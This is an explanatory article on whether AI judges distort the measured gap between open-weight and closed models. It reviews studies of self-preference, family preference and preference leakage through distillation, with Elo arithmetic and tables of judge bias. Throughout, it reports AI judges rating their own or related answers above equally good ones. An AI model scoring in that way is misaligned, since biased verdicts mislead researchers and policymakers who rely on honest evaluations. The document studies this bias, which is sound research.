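# Do AI judges distort the measured gap between open-weight and closed models?

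## How models are judged and how the gap is measured

The developer of an open-weight AI model releases its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, for anyone to download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed. The best closed models are generally more capable than the best open-weight ones, and researchers regularly publish estimates of the gap. Many of these comparisons use another language model, called a judge, to score the models, and the judge often comes from the same company as one of them. If judges give higher scores to models from their own company because of that connection, the published gap partly reflects this bias.

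An open-weight model has published weights but is not necessarily open source, because its developer may still withhold the training code and data or attach a restrictive licence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out about Llama. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, makes the same distinction and notes that some model families include both open-weight and closed models. Alibaba, for instance, lets anyone download Qwen3-235B but sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. Governments care about the gap between open-weight and closed models because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and because users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

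### Ways of scoring an answer

The cheapest method is an automatic check, which scores answers by a fixed rule, without a judge. The rule may compare the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with the key, run code against software tests, or look for a captured flag, a secret string that a model can obtain only by breaking into a practice computer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with fixed questions and known answers as the most common kind, partly because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. Automatic checks work only where someone can write down in advance what a right answer looks like.

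Reference-based grading is a little more flexible. The judge sees a known correct answer and decides only whether the model's answer matches it, so the model can phrase things in its own way. The reference matters a lot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, with the answers to each question shown in two orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution, it did so in only 3. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem on its own, but got it wrong after reading the wrong answers it was supposed to grade.

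Tasks such as writing an essay or giving advice have no single correct answer. For these, the judge can score answers one at a time, for example from one to ten, against a rubric that describes what a good answer contains. Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores are likely to shift more than head-to-head verdicts when the judge changes, so a seven from one judge may not mean the same as a seven from another.

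In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. This avoids the drifting scale, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judge models from 2023 pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in fewer than 24%. The researchers propose judging each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

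Human votes work like pairwise choices, except that a person picks the winner instead of an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

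These methods differ in how much a judge's taste can affect the result, where taste means a steady tendency to score some kinds of answer above others of equal quality. Automatic checks leave no room for it, reference-based grading leaves a little in borderline matches, and rubric scores and pairwise choices leave a lot. For example, judges can favor longer answers. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating the items in their lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 picked the padded version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 9% of the time. Human votes reflect the voters' taste instead of an AI judge's, which is one reason to read Arena's plain ratings alongside its "style control" ratings, which take account of an answer's style.

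Judges' bias towards related models also varies with the subject. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by type and found that the bias was smallest where a question had a definite answer, as in mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. A judge reading code has plenty of discretion, but the same code can also be scored with software tests, which leave a judge nothing to decide. A benchmark's subject alone therefore doesn't determine whether a judge's taste can affect its scores.

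### Judge lineage

Whether a judge's taste bears on the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on whose answers suit it, and that depends in part on where the judge comes from. Judge lineage covers the judge's developer, its model family and the models whose outputs went into its training. Drawing on the relations that Li and colleagues define, a judge and a model can share lineage in three ways:

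- They are the same model.
- They belong to the same family, like two versions or sizes of GPT, which typically share a design and much of their training data.
- They share a source of training text. One learned from the other's outputs, or both learned from the outputs of some third model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers by others. Family preference is the same tendency extended to answers from the judge's model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes family preference as overconfidence, in which a judge predicting human preferences overestimates how likely people are to prefer answers from its own family. Both definitions specify equally good answers because a strong model that gives its own answers high marks may be right.

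Models in the same family as a judge are mostly open-weight if the judge is open-weight and closed if it is closed. Exceptions include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma models, which are open-weight models from companies that also make closed ones. Distillation can link closed and open-weight models much more easily, because it requires only the closed model's answers. Li and colleagues give Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot from 2023, as an example of a student of GPT-4. A version of GPT-4 is also the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks Vicuna. A closed judge can therefore be related to both closed and open-weight models, and there is no obvious reason why it should favour only the closed ones.

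Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, leaves a detectable trace. Li and colleagues trained copies of one open-weight base model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. A small text classifier could then tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy. When the teachers acted as judges, they identified their own students about as accurately as guessing would. A judge can therefore respond to features of a related model's answers without being able to identify that model. Outsiders often can't identify related models either, because most developers don't disclose what they trained on.

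### From win rates to ratings

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Ties are common enough to need a rule. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that about 20% of the 1.37 million Arena comparisons made up to September 2024 were ties. Chiang and colleagues' method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

With more than two models in play, raw win rates mislead. A model that happened to meet weak opponents looks better than an equally good one that met strong opponents, a problem that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes in explaining why Arena does not simply average wins. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gets round this by assigning each model a single strength and choosing the strengths that best fit all the results at once. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, a model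 with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and, turning the formula round, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a rating difference of

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \, \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 about 76%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 to every rating would change no prediction. The Elo system from chess uses the same curve but updates ratings game by game. Arena began with Elo and later moved to Bradley–Terry, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation, but people still say "Elo points".

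LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a sample table of ratings from human votes. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 is rated 1074. If the table uses the 400-point scale, that 50-point gap means Gemini would win about 57% of its matchups with R1. The code's formula can also turn an AI judge's verdicts into ratings in the same format.

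### Level gap and lag

Researchers express the gap as either a level gap or a lag. The level gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one date. The lag is how many months earlier closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now.

The research group Epoch AI computes both the level gap and the lag from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the level gap, it subtracts the best open-weight model's score from the best overall score on each day and averages the differences over the period. For the lag, it takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates were a level gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight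 model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the earlier leader's.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the gap as the time between when a closed model first reaches a given score and when an open-weight model first does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several such thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months. The method measures only lags that have already ended, so it can't show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model.

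Converting a level gap into a time lag depends on how fast closed models improve. A wide gap during rapid improvement may mean a shorter lag than a narrow gap during a stall. How much any error in the level gap changes the estimated lag also depends on that speed.

### What a judge can do to the gap

Suppose a judge scores answers from a closed model and an open-weight model. Call its undue favour to a model the amount by which its average score for that model exceeds what the answers deserve, with a negative number if it marks the model down. Then

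$$\text{reported gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{undue favour to the closed model} - \text{undue favour to the open-weight model}.$$

A judge's distortion of the measured gap is, by definition, the amount it overrates the closed model minus the amount it overrates the open-weight model. A GPT judge that overrates GPT therefore does not necessarily widen the gap. If it overrates an open-weight model distilled from GPT by the same amount, the two errors cancel. If it overrates the distilled model by more, the measured gap shrinks. Finding the direction of the distortion requires measuring the judge's error on both models.

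Checking for distortion also requires a standard for what scores the answers deserve. Where an answer key exists, it can serve as the standard. For open-ended answers, researchers usually rely on human raters. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define the true score as the one human raters would give, and assume that the raters either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

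Suppose, as an invented example, that a closed model truly wins 60% of its comparisons with an open-weight model, a lead of about 70 Elo points. If a judge's net bias adds five percentage points to the closed model's win rate, the measured rate is 65%, a lead of about 108 Elo points. If the bias subtracts five percentage points, the measured rate is 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. The first measured lead is about three times the second, even though the answers are the same. A bias that subtracts more than ten percentage points would put the open-weight model ahead. If closed models' ratings rise by ten Elo points a month and the judge's bias is the same for successive closed models, a true lag of seven months would be measured as nearly eleven months with the first judge and three and a half with the second.

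The same five percentage points distort the Elo gap more when one model already wins most comparisons. Moving a win rate from 80% to 85% adds about 60 Elo points, and moving it from 90% to 95% adds about 130.

Undue favour does not require taste at all. Lee and colleagues work out what happens when a judge that marks answers right or wrong is merely error-prone. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The score it reports is, on average,

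$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0).$$

With their illustrative values of 0.9 for $q_1$ and 0.7 for $q_0$, a closed model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, and an open-weight model that is right 60% of the time scores 66%. The measured gap is 12 points instead of the true 20, even though $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the same for both models. In terms of the identity, the judge marked the closed model down by two points and the open-weight model up by six. Pairwise verdicts shrink the gap in the same way. If a judge picks the worse answer one time in five, regardless of which model wrote it, a 60% win rate falls to 56% and a 70-point Elo gap falls to about 42. So a smaller gap under a weaker judge is not evidence that the judge favors open-weight models, because errors made at the same rates for both would also shrink the gap.

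A judge's error rate can also differ between the models it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the marks from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, an error of 17.5 points in Qwen's favour. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, so its error also favoured Qwen, the opposite of what its membership of the Gemma family would suggest. In mathematics, the same judges were off by only four or five points. Both of the models being marked are open-weight, so these results do not estimate the gap between open and closed models.

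## The case that judges from closed-model families widen the gap

AI judges could widen the gap because researchers usually choose a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as the judge. If judges overrate answers from their own family, closed models receive most of the undue favour, because few judges come from open-weight families. In the identity above, the favour to the closed model is then positive and the favour to the open-weight model is close to zero, so the reported gap exceeds the true gap by roughly the favour to the closed model.

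At least in medicine, researchers use closed models as judges more often than open-weight ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges and found that 67% used OpenAI models, 26% Google's, 20% Anthropic's, 19% Meta's, 18% Alibaba's and 10% DeepSeek's. The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies used several judges. Google's share includes its open-weight Gemma models.

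In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call the other premise "LLM Narcissism". They warn that GPT-4 may favour answers from systems that run on GPT-4 even where human assessors see no meaningful difference, and that this distorts rankings. The argument requires only that closed judges be more common than open-weight ones, not more biased. It is stronger if they are also more biased, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues report in *Play Favorites* (2025) that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families while Llama and Mistral judges do not.

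### The first measurements, from 2023

The evidence for self-preference goes back to models that are long out of date. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight areas such as writing, maths and coding. Three closed models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1) and three open-weight models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) answered them. AI judges compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

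GPT-4 agreed with the human voters about as often as the voters agreed with each other. With ties excluded, its pairwise verdicts on the first-round answers matched a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans matched 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Its agreement with the voters was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for very unequal ones. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

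A judge that usually agrees with humans can still be biased, because the 15% of verdicts that differ may mostly favour the same model. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that judges favour themselves, because the same judges also overrated some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the differences were small for the amount of data. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they considered hard.

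A second comparison shows how such a bonus could change a gap. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced QLoRA, a way to fine-tune large models with less memory, and used it to make Guanaco, a family of open-weight chatbots. They entered Guanaco in a tournament against other chatbots on 80 prompts. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each pair of answers. GPT-4 also judged pairs of answers to the same prompts. The researchers converted each set of verdicts into Elo ratings, with every model starting at 1,000.

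| Model | Weights | Elo from humans | Elo from GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | 1176 | 1348 | +172 |
| Guanaco-65B | open | 1023 | 1022 | −1 |
| Guanaco-7B | open | 1010 | 879 | −131 |
| Guanaco-33B | open | 1009 | 992 | −17 |
| Vicuna-13B | open | 984 | 974 | −10 |
| Guanaco-13B | open | 975 | 913 | −62 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 916 | 966 | +50 |
| Bard (Google) | closed | 909 | 902 | −7 |

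When humans were the judges, GPT-4 led Guanaco-65B, the best open-weight model, by 153 points, which corresponds to winning 71% of comparisons between the two. When GPT-4 was the judge, its lead more than doubled to 326 points, or 87% of comparisons.

Some of that difference could come from careless human voting. The Mechanical Turk workers agreed only moderately with one another, and a more consistent judge would report a wider gap even if it were unbiased. But random errors pull every model's rating towards the average, so removing them should push every rating away from it. GPT-4's rating moved from 176 points above 1,000 to 348 above, but Guanaco-65B's stayed where it was and GPT-3.5's moved closer to 1,000, from 84 points below to 34 below. Noise alone does not explain that pattern. Dettmers and colleagues read GPT-4's rating of itself as a possible sign of bias and called for more research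 on it. With only 80 prompts, the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

### Why a judge might favour its own answers

In these tests nobody told the judge which answers were its own. Researchers have proposed two explanations for how it could favour them anyway.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

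No human rated the quality of the summaries, so a model that preferred its own could have been right. The researchers offer an indirect check. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judge the same pairs of summaries correctly, the shares in which each prefers its own must add up to 100%. The actual shares added up to more, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary, and at least one of them was wrong.

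Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to pick out their own, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on articles from one news source had the same effect on articles from another. The researchers also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these copies showed the same linear relationship. This makes it less likely that the link was a side effect of one kind of training.

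In a further test, they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference to their preferences on the other dataset, or to Llama 2's on either.

Panickssery and colleagues describe these findings as initial evidence. A feature such as length could both help a model recognise its own summaries and earn them higher marks. Recognition also doesn't easily explain why judges favour related models, since the teacher models in *Preference Leakage* could not reliably identify their own students' answers.

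The other explanation is that judges favor text that is predictable to them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a given language model, so low perplexity means predictable text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it generates them from words to which it assigns high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes.

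They first measured self-preference in eight judges, as the difference between two rates of agreement with human voters:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own answer} \mid \text{humans prefer it}) - P(\text{judge picks rival's answer} \mid \text{humans prefer it}).$$

GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with voters in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the rival's, a difference of 0.520. Two open-weight judges, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed substantial bias, and three others slightly underrated their own answers.

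The score of 0.520 is weaker evidence than it looks, because voters' errors inflate this measure for any model that usually wins. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. Suppose a model's answer is truly better in 90 comparisons out of 100, and voters pick the worse answer one time in ten. They would then choose the rival 18 times, nine of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with only half of those 18 votes but with 81 of the 82 votes for the model, and so would score 0.49 without any bias. An error rate of one in ten is realistic, because it would make two voters agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% in MT-Bench.

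Wataoka and colleagues then compared verdicts with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the judges chose the more predictable answer more often, and in four of the six they could test, the tendency was stronger than in human voters. Those four judges chose other models' answers about as often as their own when the answers were equally predictable. If that holds generally, self-preference arises mostly because judges favor predictable text.

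The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two judges that matter most for the argument, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The six judges it included were all small open-weight models. A follow-up with Llama 2 and Llama 3 found the same tendency but had no human votes on those models' own answers.

Two newer studies disagree about how much predictability explains. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight families compared one another's answers. On average, a judge gave each token in a same-family answer about twice the probability it gave each token in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. The researchers caution that this is a statistical association, because something else might make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to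 the judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more closely associated with answer length and a judge's ability to recognise its own answers than with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model.

Which models benefit depends on which explanation is correct. A judge that favours answers it recognises as its own helps one model, or perhaps a few closely related ones, whereas a judge that favours predictable text helps any model that writes in a similar way, including open-weight ones.

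### A medical study with newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects for GPT judges. The study had eight models answer 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service. Six of the models were closed, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then saw all eight answers to a question, without model names and in random order, scored them on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

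The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares how different judges rank the same answer. If $r_k$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to an answer written by model $j$, then

$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j.$$

A value of +1 means a model ranked its own answer one place higher than the other seven judges did on average. Because every judge ranks the same text, writing better answers does not by itself raise a model's value.

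| Judge | Weights | Answer Rank Bias (95% interval) | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | +2.94 (2.84 to 3.04) | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | closed | +2.22 (2.12 to 2.33) | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | +1.24 (1.16 to 1.32) | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | +0.97 (0.92 to 1.02) | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | open | +0.73 (0.61 to 0.85) | 30.2% |
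| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | +0.68 (0.58 to 0.79) | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | +0.65 (0.53 to 0.76) | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | open | +0.32 (0.23 to 0.42) | 18.8% |

Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and the two GPT judges did so most strongly. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate against its seven rivals implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, slightly below the middle of the field. The six closed judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.45 places, compared with 0.53 for the two open-weight Qwen judges. The argument depends on this pattern, in which the most popular judges are the most biased and the open-weight judges do little to offset them.

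The size of the bonus is not fully comparable across judges. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers at about second place, so Opus could raise them by only one place, and it did so almost every time. Some of that may be good judgment, since most of the panel also ranked Opus first. The Qwen models could have raised their own answers much further but raised them only a little.

The bias survived several changes to the set-up. Without the five criteria, it averaged 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. When the judges saw which model had written each answer, on 200 questions, the average fell by 0.09 places. This counts somewhat against the self-recognition account, under which names should have strengthened the effect. In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the conversation's length.

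Judges also seem to favour the other model in their family. On average, they ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it does not isolate favour towards the other model. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the family average would have been about half the self-preference figure, or roughly 0.6.

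Doctors have not finished rating the answers, so the study compares each judge with the other judges, not with a measure of clinical quality. GPT-5.6 Sol may be overrating its own answers, or the other judges may be underrating them.

### From favouring oneself to favouring closed models

All of these biases favor a judge's own answers or those of its family, so they widen the gap when the closed model in the comparison belongs to that family. For the gap to widen more generally, closed judges would also have to overrate other companies' closed models relative to open-weight ones.

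In the *QLoRA* tournament, GPT-4 rated the two OpenAI models higher than human raters did and Google's Bard slightly lower. Bard trailed Guanaco-65B by 114 points under human raters and by 120 under GPT-4, so using GPT-4 as the judge barely changed that gap. But it more than doubled the gap between GPT-4 itself and Guanaco.

The medical study raises a similar difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol moves its own answers from about fifth place to second, past roughly three others. The panel placed the Qwen answers at 6.5 and 7.0 on average, so most of the overtaken answers probably came from other closed models. The level gap here is measured from Claude Opus 5, the leading closed model, which has an average place of 1.9. Favouring GPT's answers could therefore change which closed model leads without much changing the distance between the leader and Qwen. Ansari and colleagues report each judge's bias towards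 its own answers, but not where the GPT judges placed Claude's answers relative to Qwen's.

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models, three closed and nine open-weight, answer medical questions from HealthBench and grade their own and one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria written by people. They report how far each judge overrated or underrated every model, compared with the majority verdict of a five-model panel and after subtracting the judge's general leniency or strictness. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.9, and it underrated those of the nine open-weight models by 0.8 on average. Even when its own answers are excluded, GPT-5 widened the average gap between closed and open-weight models by about 2.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated GPT-5 by 1.9 points, slightly more than it overrated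 itself, and underrated the open-weight models by 0.4 on average.

These are the best figures for the claim that closed judges favour closed models in general, but they depend on who was on the panel. Four of its five members were open-weight, and GPT-5 was not on it. Two of the open-weight members, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored GPT-5 below the panel's verdict, by 7.5 and 3.3 points respectively. If open-weight judges undervalue GPT-5, the panel's verdict on it is too low, and closed judges that score it correctly will appear to overrate it. Only human ratings of the same answers could show whether closed judges overrate GPT-5 or open-weight judges underrate it.

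Rating errors also varied widely among the open-weight models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 underrated Gemma 3 27B by 2.6 points and OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss-120b by 1.5, but overrated Llama 4 Maverick by 2.5, more than it overrated either Claude model. Using GPT-5 as the judge therefore widens the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B by 4.6 points but narrows the gap with Llama 4 Maverick by half a point.

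## The case that the same judges narrow the gap

A closed judge can also overrate an open-weight model, as GPT-5 did with Llama 4 Maverick, and the way open-weight models are trained gives a general reason to expect this. Many developers have trained them on closed models' answers, which are good and cheap to collect. The open-weight models then pick up the closed models' tone, layout and phrasing. If a judge rewards those features, an open-weight model scores higher than its answers deserve and the measured gap shrinks.

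The judge may give extra credit because a related model's text resembles its own and is therefore more predictable to it, or because it mistakes a confident, tidy answer for a correct one, as all readers tend to. Switching to an unrelated judge would remove the first bias but would not help much with the second, since good style can mislead an unrelated judge or a human just as easily.

### Imitation models in 2023

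Vicuna's developers reported in March 2023 that their open-weight chatbot had reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) write in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that claims like this one led many people to believe that closed models would soon have no advantage. The researchers tested that belief by building their own imitations of ChatGPT.

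"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports on open-weight models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The models were versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. Then 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

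Automatic checks gave a very different result. Imitating ChatGPT's general conversation did not improve the models on any of the three benchmarks, which covered academic subjects, programming and factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, it made them worse:

| Extra training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
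| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. In the last row, the 13B model closed seven of the eleven points between itself and ChatGPT, which shows that distillation can transfer real ability when the training data closely match the test. When a judge gives a distilled model higher marks, some of the increase may therefore be deserved.

Training models to imitate ChatGPT in general mostly taught them its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was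 completely wrong.

The workers' ratings and the benchmark scores don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different tasks. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding and non-English prompts, which the workers could not reliably check. An imitation model may really be about as useful as ChatGPT for some everyday requests. But Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers who lacked expertise or time missed factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative.

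GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison and showed the same trends as the workers, except that it preferred ChatGPT's answers slightly more often. If anything, then, it widened the gap a little compared with the workers' ratings. GPT-4 narrowed the gap only when compared with factual accuracy, and by that standard the workers were also too generous to the imitations. The 2023 episode is therefore good evidence that judges can mistake style for ability, but poor evidence that GPT-4 favoured the imitations because they were related to it.

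Two other results from that year count against a large lineage bonus. As Gudibande and colleagues increased the training data from 20 million to 150 million tokens, their imitation models' use of lists became much more like ChatGPT's, but GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat. A bonus for resemblance should have raised those ratings, unless falling accuracy cancelled it out. In the *QLoRA* tournament, GPT-4 rated itself far higher than human raters did, but it didn't do the same for Vicuna-13B.

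### How much a judge favours its students

A lineage bonus is easier to isolate when researchers control what each model learns from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues trained student models from Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, two open-weight base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each student learned from 30,000 answers by a single teacher, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. The teachers then judged the students' answers against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

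On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs beat one trained on Gemini's outputs in 55.1% of matches when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged the same answers. These win rates correspond to a 36-point Elo lead with GPT-4o as judge and a 94-point deficit with Gemini.

Li and colleagues turn such disagreements into a preference leakage score. For each student, they take the win rate that its own teacher gave it, subtract the average of the two judges' figures, and divide by that average. The score is the mean of the results for the two students. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so here the score is

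$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%.$$

A score of zero means that the two judges agree. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score across both benchmarks depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the author of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
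| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author is itself a student of the judge (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| The author is itself a student of the judge (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| Same family, close version | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant version | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a first student learned from the judge's answers and a second student learned from the first one's, yet the bonus barely shrank. An open-weight developer could therefore benefit from a closed model's style without using that model, by training on text from another open-weight model that was trained on the closed model's answers.

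The last two rows suggest a much smaller bonus in ordinary use, where the judge is often a different version from the one that wrote the training data. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the close versions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro for the distant ones. But the random errors of weaker judges also lower the score, so the difference between versions may not explain the whole drop.

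The bonus also varied with the teachers. Scores ranged from 16% to 28% when Gemini was one of the two judges, but from −0.1% to 1.7% when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. The score alone cannot show which judge caused a disagreement. Three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, which showed that Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. That order fits the argument that the judges narrow the gap, because the two closed judges were more biased than Llama, though 100 questions is a small sample.

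Much of the bonus seems to come from style. In a later run, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content, and the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was only 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from answers the teacher had written. Mixing in text by people or other models lowered the score roughly in proportion to the amount added, and there was no threshold of teacher-written text below which the bonus disappeared.

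All these matches were between two small open-weight students, so they don't directly measure the effect on the gap between open-weight and closed models. That effect depends heavily on which closed model is in the comparison. When GPT-4o judges a match between itself and its own student, both get a bonus. If the bonus grows with resemblance, as the table suggests, GPT-4o's own answers should get the larger one, and the gap would widen, though by less than it would against an unrelated open-weight model. The gap should narrow most clearly when the judge taught the open-weight model but has no connection to the closed one, for example when Claude compares a GPT model with a student of Claude.

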